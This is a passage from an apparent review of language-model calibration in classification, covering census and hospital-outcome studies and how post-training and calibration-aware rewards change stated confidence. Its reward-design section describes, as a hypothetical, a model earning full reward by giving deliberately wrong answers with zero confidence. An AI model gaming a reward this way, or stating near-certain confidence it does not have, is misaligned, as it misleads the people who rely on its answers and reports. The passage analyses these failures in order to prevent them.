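The average score then equals the base rate, so if 30 of 1,000 patients died, the scores average 3%. This is guaranteed only for the training cases, and a flexible classifier trained on too little data can still be badly overconfident on new ones.

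The labels also reflect how the class was defined. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 31 models on hospital data, counted patients who died within 30 days as readmitted. A classifier learns this convention from the labels, but a language model that sees only the word "readmitted" might give a low probability of readmission to a patient who is about to die.

Labels also supply the base rate. Suppose a set of symptoms multiplies the odds of sepsis by four. A patient with these symptoms has a 73% risk in a unit where 40% of patients have sepsis, but a risk of about 8% on a ward where 2% have it, even though the description of the patient can be identical in both places.

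Finally, labels show how often cases with a given score have the outcome. A prompt can include the definition and, if known, the base rate, but it can't supply this link between scores and frequencies.

### Census questions with uncertain answers

In their census study, Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models, with 2 to 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on five yes/no questions: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether they have a job, whether they moved house in the past year, whether they travel more than 20 minutes to work, and whether they have public health insurance. The models predicted each answer from the respondent's other answers.

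Cruz and colleagues based the multiple-choice questions on the census questionnaire and averaged the label readout over both orders of the options. In a second version, they asked for the probability as a number, began the answer with "0." and took the most likely next digits. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 0.6 to 2.9 million labelled responses.

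The table gives the AUROC of the best of the 17 models on each question.

| Question | Best model, answer letters | Best model, stated number | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Employment | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Travel time | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Public insurance | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Moved house | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

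Choosing the best of 17 after seeing the results makes the language models look better than they are, and XGBoost still scores best in every row. But most of the language models beat logistic regression at predicting income without any labelled cases, which is impressive, though none beat it at predicting whether people moved house.

Calibration was much worse. These are the results for income:

| System | ECE, letters | Brier score, letters | ECE, stated | Brier score, stated |
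|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.18, and XGBoost had 0.00 and 0.13. About 37% of the respondents earned more than $50,000, so predicting 0.37 for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.233. With answer letters, the instruction-tuned Llama had a worse Brier score than that, even though its AUROC was 0.86. Logistic regression had a lower AUROC, 0.79, but its probabilities were far better.

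Base and instruction-tuned models erred in opposite directions when they answered with letters. Base models overstated the uncertainty, with scores that clustered around 0.5, while instruction-tuned models understated it, with many scores near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was on average 7 percentage points less confident than its accuracy warranted, and the instruction-tuned version was 22 points too confident. Both had the same AUROC. (The next section explains how training produces this difference.)

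The overconfidence did not depend on how many facts the prompt included. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten facts about each person, starting with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income. Across these prompts, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the instruction-tuned one.

Asking for a number improved the calibration of most instruction-tuned models but slightly lowered AUROC on four of the five questions, probably because stated numbers produce many ties. GPT-4o mini's ECE on income fell from 0.24 to 0.05, close to that of logistic regression, but its stated numbers had an ECE of 0.23 on employment and 0.22 on moving house. Every question had at least one well-calibrated model, though not always the same one, and finding it required labelled cases.

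Some scores were also miscalibrated by race. With the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, Black respondents received income scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. A lender that used these scores would in effect require Black applicants to have a higher chance of a high income than Asian applicants. Race had little direct influence on the scores. Cruz and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain part of the gap, because it inflates the scores of likely high earners and so helps groups that have more of them.

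### Next-word probability and pre-test probability

A pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate, before a test, of the chance that a patient has a disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models can estimate it. The study used the records of 660 hospital patients whose charts physicians had reviewed for sepsis (43% of patients), arrhythmia (16%) and congestive heart failure (11%). A template turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a long sentence.

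The two models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, both instruction-tuned. Gao and colleagues extracted a probability from each in three ways: reading the token probabilities of "A. Yes" and "B. No", asking for a percentage, and feeding the model's internal representation of the text into an XGBoost classifier trained on the diagnoses. They compared the results with those of XGBoost trained directly on the original numbers.

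Neither of the methods without labels did better than guessing, with a mean AUROC of 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages. The token probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so the model gave nearly the same answer for every patient. The ECE of a constant score is its distance from the base rate. For a score of 0.33, that is 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia and 0.22 for heart failure, close to the 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21 reported for Mistral's token probabilities. On sepsis, the token probabilities had a slightly better ECE than the trained classifier's 0.09, but only because sepsis happened to be common among these patients.

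Stated percentages were unstable too. Llama's percentages for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, which fell to 0.01 when Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description. A patient's sex can't contain that much information about heart failure. More likely, the new wording moved the model from one percentage it often gives to another that happened to be near the base rate.

The classifier trained on the models' internal representations did much better and nearly matched the benchmark on sepsis. So the models encoded useful information about the patients that their answers didn't reflect. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found the same in four Llama and Qwen models, using a public dataset of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They averaged the models' internal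 activations separately for women who did and didn't develop diabetes, then scored other women by where their activations fell between the two averages. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as conventional classifiers on these data.

When Liu and colleagues instead asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate risk as "high" or "low", it flagged 88% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% of those who did not. Nobody had chosen that trade-off, though it might suit some clinics. Stating in the prompt how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm rarely helped. Only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly both when missed cases were made worse and when false alarms were. Reading the risk from the activations avoids this problem, but computing the two averages requires labelled patients, so this method is itself a way of training a classifier.

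### What changed with newer models

The near-random rankings in the pre-test study seem to come largely from its models, since stronger models rank patients much better. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) prompted a Mistral 7B model on four other hospital tasks and again got AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.63.

*TRIAGE* (2026) compared probabilities stated by GPT-5.1 with those from GRU-D, a neural network trained on series of measurements from intensive care. GPT-5.1 had a lower AUROC than GRU-D for both death in hospital (0.839 against 0.871) and sepsis within the next six hours (0.722 against 0.897). For sepsis, the gap was wider in the area under the precision-recall curve (0.093 against 0.566). GPT-5.1's ECE was 0.085 for death and 0.161 for sepsis.

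In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared prompted models with trained classifiers on five outcomes from a US hospital's records. The table compares the label readout from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 labelled cases.

| Outcome | Base rate | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, XGBoost | ECE, Qwen | ECE, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
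| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.756 | 0.809 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 44.9% | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The prompted model ranked patients by risk of death as well as XGBoost did, but its probabilities were worse calibrated for death than for any other outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily as outcomes became more common, as we would expect if its average score hardly depended on the base rate.

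Lee and colleagues also tested MedJev, a decision model that they had adapted to medicine. It reached an AUROC of 0.926 for death in hospital, but its average prediction was 31%, twelve times the actual death rate. Its ranking may also owe something to the adaptation, which used clinical notes from the same hospital database. (Later sections cover decision models and the correction that Lee and colleagues applied.)

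Lee and colleagues conclude that trained models do better on outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. This makes sense, because general medical knowledge helps a lot in predicting who will die but little in predicting when a particular emergency department will admit someone. The sepsis result fits this explanation less well, since sepsis is a medical condition. But the sepsis label depends on exact criteria and a six-hour window, both of which a classifier can learn from examples.

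The best result for a prompted model's calibration comes from Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*. They gave GPT-5 intensive care patients' notes up to some moment and asked about later events, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. On 500 questions, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.795, an ECE of 0.042 and a Brier score of 0.146. Always stating the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.200. The open model gpt-oss-120b barely improved on that, with a Brier score of 0.199, although its AUROC of 0.699 shows that it could rank the cases to some extent. Another language model wrote the questions and took the answers from later notes, and the comparison did not include a conventional classifier.

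Better prompts have not enabled language models to match trained classifiers either. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested five prompting strategies with six models on seven clinical outcomes. Adding examples to the prompt raised AUROC by up to 0.08, but no strategy made a language model outperform the traditional classifiers on any outcome. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's AUROC by 0.09 in that study, but in *GLoC-EHR* (2026) it lowered the AUROC of two other models, which already scored far below every trained model.

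None of these comparisons includes a model from the GPT-6 generation, which may well rank patients better. But a model can't infer the death rate on a particular ward from general ability alone.

### Guessing in advance where a prompt will work

An organisation without labelled cases would like to know beforehand whether a model suits its task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for ways to tell, using 31 public datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. Predicting each dataset's designated outcome gave 31 tasks, and they created 285 more by hiding one of the features and predicting it from the others. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these tasks without giving them examples.

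GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 on the designated outcomes, but its AUROC ranged from above 0.9 on some tasks to the level of guessing or worse on others. Across all the tasks, 19% of the variance in its AUROC came from differences between datasets and 81% from differences between tasks on the same dataset. A good result on one outcome is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict another outcome well for the same people. Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a trained XGBoost model, the share of variance due to differences between datasets rose to 53%.

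The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama. In many tasks the scores were too high or too low across the whole range. A model can have this fault and also be overconfident, although Ren and colleagues present their result as contradicting earlier findings of overconfidence. Overconfidence pushes scores towards 0 and 1, while a wrong implicit base rate shifts them all in the same direction.

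They then tested which signals predict AUROC without labels:

- **Self-assessment.** The model read a description of the task and predicted its own AUROC or rated its ability. This was useless for the smaller models and only moderately informative for GPT-4o.
- **Hidden features.** The average AUROC at predicting the other columns of the dataset was a poor guide for every model, as one would expect from the large variation within datasets.
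- **Average confidence.** This tracked AUROC well for GPT-4o but much less for the other models.
- **Spread of the scores.** The standard deviation of the risk scores was the best single signal for all four models. It explained 60% of the variance in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama.

The spread is informative because a common failure is giving everyone nearly the same score, as happened in the pre-test study. GPT-4o mini had an average AUROC of 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall. But scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 when, for example, half are 0.1 and half are 0.9. Scores that extreme are often overconfident when outcomes are uncertain, so a wide spread is a sign of good ranking but not of good calibration. There were also clear exceptions, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the spread only to screen out unpromising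 tasks before testing on labelled data.

On tasks where a model ranked cases well, its predictions also tended to be more accurate when its scores were more extreme. Such a model can still help decide which cases to pass to a person, even if its scores are wrong as probabilities.

### When prompting is the better choice

The most obvious advantage of prompting is that it can be used before anyone has thousands of labelled cases of a new disease or a new kind of fraud. A prompted model can also take on new questions, like those about dialysis, without retraining, and it can use whatever facts are available. In the census study, AUROC rose with each added pair of features for nearly every model. A conventional classifier would generally need retraining for each added pair.

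Prompted models also have an advantage with free text, which conventional classifiers for tables can't read directly. Zhu and colleagues predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. Without any training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898. GatorTron, an older kind of language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled notes, had 0.880. The test set contained only 20 deaths, so each of these figures has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the lead over GatorTron could be due to chance. The models scored up to 0.979 on discharge summaries, but those are written after the outcome, so a model can recognise a death in them without predicting it.

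On tables of measurements, however, the best classifiers trained on the full data did better than GPT-5, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.81 for death in hospital, and 0.83 compared with 0.66 for readmission. Adding the measurements to a prompt that contained the discharge summary lowered GPT-5's AUROC for death from 0.976 to 0.920.

Prompting can also beat a trained classifier when labels are very scarce. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.86 when predicting deaths from the tables, while the best classifier trained on ten cases scored 0.80. On a simpler dataset of COVID-19 patients, however, a conventional classifier reached 0.99 with only ten cases. Lee and colleagues also found that the number of labels a conventional classifier needed to match MedJev's ranking varied widely by outcome. The classifier needed about 100 for admissions predicted after two hours, 200 for admissions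 predicted at triage and for long stays, and 1,000 for readmissions, while 1,000 were not enough for deaths.

In many places, the realistic alternative to a prompted model is a person's unaided estimate, which can be poor. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, a 2023 study, compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on the same written cases. In a case where the reference probability of pneumonia was 25% to 42%, the median estimate was 72% for GPT-4 and 80% for the clinicians. In a breast cancer case where the reference probability was 0.2% to 0.3%, the median was 1% for GPT-4 and 5% for the clinicians. GPT-4 was closer in both cases, but its breast cancer estimate was still several times too high.

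An organisation with enough labels can train a language model as its classifier. *TRIAGE* fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to output only the label, and it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.697 for a prompted Qwen3 of the same size and 0.839 for GPT-5.1. The model's knowledge of language still helps after such training. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, a trained Mistral predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.887 when the records described each event in words, and 0.772 when they contained only clinical codes.

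## How does training change a model's confidence?

In the census study, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but only the instruction-tuned version was overconfident. Their training optimised different things. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually add further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind those people prefer. In reinforcement learning on correctness, the model writes many answers to each of a set of questions with known solutions, and training makes the correct answers more likely.

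### Why predicting text tends to give calibrated answers

Base models learn by minimising log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that on a large group of two-option questions, a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7, but the text continues with that option only 60% of the time. The average log loss on these questions is −0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it should soon correct an error this simple.

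Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of this argument. Take a set of possible texts, such as all those to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to the set, and a the share of real text that falls in it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the set by a factor s, and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. The log loss changes by

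−a · ln s + ln(1 − m + m·s)

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is m − a, so some small rescaling lowers the loss unless m equals a. This argument does not require the model to be accurate. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model that assigns 1/365 to each date is calibrated, although any date it names will almost certainly be wrong.

The result also applies only to text like the training text, so it does not guarantee calibrated risks for hospital patients.

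For answers longer than one token, the argument needs an extra condition, which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. To make every answer that means "Paris" less likely, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. It can do this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". That prediction is easy for a short factual answer but hard for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first.

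Researchers measured calibration in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that had the most common meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems, because their most common answer was nearly always right but many runs ended in other answers.

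### What changes when training rewards good answers

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained an early demonstration that later training can undo this calibration. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward.

A simple calculation shows why a reward for correctness has this effect. Suppose that option A is right with probability p and option B otherwise, and the model chooses A with probability π. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

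π · p + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A is correct with probability p, and the model chooses A with probability π. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If p = 0.6, choosing A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.60. The average reward is linear in π, so it is highest at π = 1 whenever p is above one half. Log loss in this example would instead be lowest at π = 0.6. Always choosing the likelier answer gets the most questions right, but the probability of the chosen token then no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right.

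Preference training can also make a model miscalibrated. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At best, the model learns how often people prefer one answer to another, not how often an answer is correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their choices can favour confidence directly. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version with added DPO was significantly miscalibrated.

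The chat format may also affect a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
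|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but the ECE fell in both cases, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The released model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that the other methods damage it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides more direct evidence of damage. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362 on a set of competition problems.

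Supervised fine-tuning can make a confidence threshold more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer was below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

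Not every released model is badly calibrated. In the same study, GLM-4 without further training, an open model with 9 billion parameters, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks. Developers considering an instruction-tuned model should therefore measure its calibration rather than assume it is poor.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same decisions

The most direct comparison for classifiers comes from Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, with 500 examples for each: CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels messages as safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on a similar dataset for each task that was not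 used in training: OpenBookQA, which has science questions, and XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

In each case, confidence was the probability of the chosen label's token. Reinforcement learning used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with an above-average reward more likely. The reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for the smallest model, in percent.

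| Test set | Accuracy: before | Supervised | GRPO | ECE: before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.49 | 68.55 | 73.67 | 29.91 | 7.36 | 24.39 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.80 | 79.20 | 86.17 | 18.97 | 4.60 | 11.52 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.20 | 83.73 | 87.80 | 16.17 | 3.52 | 12.20 |
| XSTest | 74.89 | 76.00 | 79.78 | 22.97 | 11.93 | 20.22 |

The larger models showed the same pattern. GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but supervised fine-tuning gave lower ECE in all 12.

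GRPO seems to have lowered the ECE only by making more answers correct. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the 1.7B model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 97% before training, 98% after GRPO and 76% after supervised fine-tuning. Confidence after GRPO was therefore still nearly constant and would have been little help in finding the 26% of answers that were wrong.

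The models trained with GRPO reasoned before giving a label, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the label immediately, so some of the gap in calibration may come from the reasoning and not from the training method. Reasoning is unlikely to explain all of it, since Gemma 4 31B's letter probabilities were far too extreme even with reasoning switched off. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best version of each trained model by its performance on the test set, which probably makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

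### Why the last token carries so little information

Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for the cause of the overconfidence. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows in some of its runs, so they sampled 64 answers to each question from the models before training and checked how often the chosen label had a probability above 0.99. Depending on the model, it did in 97.6% to 99.9% of answers on CommonsenseQA and 94.6% to 99.8% on the moderation data. The models produced almost no moderately confident answers that training could have reinforced.

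A second experiment tested whether the label simply repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues took cases that a model had labelled with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from other cases that ended in a different label. The model switched to the new label at least 92% of the time, usually with a probability close to 1. This supports the earlier point that after reasoning, the label's probability mainly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

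The 64-sample test does not fully explain the failure. Even if some runs had moderate confidence, a reward for correctness would not favour them, because a correct label receives a reward of 1 whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues make a similar point. If a label began with a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, each reward for a correct answer would push it higher.

Their solution is to train the label token separately, using a log loss with a small weight, while GRPO still adjusts the reasoning. If the model's label is correct, the target is a probability of 1 for that label, and if it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. They did not use the correct label as the target when the model was wrong because the model might then give a label that contradicts its reasoning.

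The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Test set | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with the label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 | 78.4 / 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 | 92.5 / 3.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 88.9 / 7.6 |
| XSTest | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 | 85.4 / 10.3 |

The new loss lowered the ECE in every case at little or no cost in accuracy, but on three of the four test sets supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated. Some overconfidence is built into the method. Consider a group of answers that the model cannot tell apart, of which a share p are correct. With K options, the average target for the chosen label is

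p + (1 − p) / K

The target is always above p, the fraction of answers that are correct, unless every answer is correct. In a two-class moderation task where 70% of answers are correct, the target would be 0.85.

### Including calibration in the reward

Another approach is to have the model write a confidence after its reasoning and to reward it for getting that number right as well as the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

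R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

Suppose the answer is correct with probability p. The expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score, which an earlier section showed to be (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This simplifies to

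E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states q = p, and that maximum is p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. The model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to estimate.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss, another proper scoring rule, could also favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

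Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | ECE |
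|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's ECE of 0.53 shows that the calibration a model gains from predicting text does not extend to the confidences it writes down. After training on correctness alone, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as the error rate, and the AUROC was 0.50, so the model must have stated a confidence of nearly 100% almost every time. The calibration reward reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

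Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward, not from extra reasoning about uncertainty. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on correctness and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

The gains shrank on new question sets, where the ECE of 0.21 is still too high for most decisions with a strict threshold. When the model answered the same question several times on those sets, its confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1. The reward also covers only the chosen answer, so in a task with several classes it does not train a probability for a rare, dangerous class that the model did not choose.

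Later studies disagree about how well such rewards work. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that existing methods of this kind improve calibration but lower accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that the Brier term gives a weak and unstable training signal for long answers, because sampled answers differ much more in what they claim than in how well their confidence fits. This matters less for classification, where every answer is a single label. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a supervised calibration stage before reinforcement learning improved calibration, discrimination and accuracy for all five methods it tested, including that of Damani and colleagues. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen moderate confidences that a model never produces.

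### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and there is good evidence that this can help them state their confidence more accurately. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four underlying models. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

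On trivia questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart. Higher accuracy does not explain the difference, since the models were right 72.7% and 71.8% of the time, respectively. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence band. Yoon and colleagues also stopped the reasoning models at different points and found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Removing the parts where a model considered alternatives or went back on a step made its calibration worse.

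Damani and colleagues, however, cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models became more overconfident with deeper reasoning. They also cite *AbstentionBench*, in which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer. In their own experiment, training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers raised the ECE of its stated confidence on new question sets from 0.40 to 0.46.

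Separating the reasoning from the reward that trained it helps reconcile these results. Considering alternatives can provide evidence about whether an answer is right, but a reward for correctness does not encourage the model to report that evidence. How much the model's stated confidence reflects the evidence therefore depends on the rest of its training, which differs between models.

The effect also depends on when and how confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one Qwen model on mathematics problems and measured confidence by how concentrated their next-token probabilities were. Before reasoning, the version trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.320 compared with 0.594 for the original model. After reasoning, its confidence helped select among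 its own answers. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the same procedure lowered the accuracy of the version with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%. These figures concern ranking, not calibration, but they show that confidence can be useful at one stage of a model's output and misleading at another.

When a classifier has to reason before choosing a label, the evidence favours asking it to state its confidence afterwards over reading the probability of the final label. But nearly all the tests behind this evidence used questions with one right answer, so they do not show whether reasoning helps when the outcome itself is uncertain.

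### Benchmarks that favour guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess can only help the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

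They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. If a correct answer earns 1 point and p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is above the stated threshold t, so the model should answer when p exceeds t and decline otherwise. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), and 9 points at 0.9. This rule is equivalent to the earlier cost threshold, with a loss of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer and 1 for a missed correct answer.

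Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much benchmark scoring has affected the confidence of released models. The best evidence that it could comes from an experiment by Damani and colleagues, who used right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward. Their model ended up stating nearly 100% confidence every time. The proposed penalty would test only whether a model declines to answer at the right times. A model could learn to do this at a few common thresholds without producing a probability that a hospital could compare with a 5% threshold.

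Developers are also less likely to correct a fault that they don't measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model families and found no calibration results in the reports on recent releases. They note that the earlier GPT-4 report did include such results, but OpenAI did not continue the practice. They describe the review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. This would take little extra work for most benchmarks, since the score can be calculated from a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was correct. Reporting how often a model answers wrongly or declines to answer would also help, but those rates describe only one trade-off between errors and abstentions.

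## How many labelled cases does it take to correct the probabilities, and when does the correction fail?

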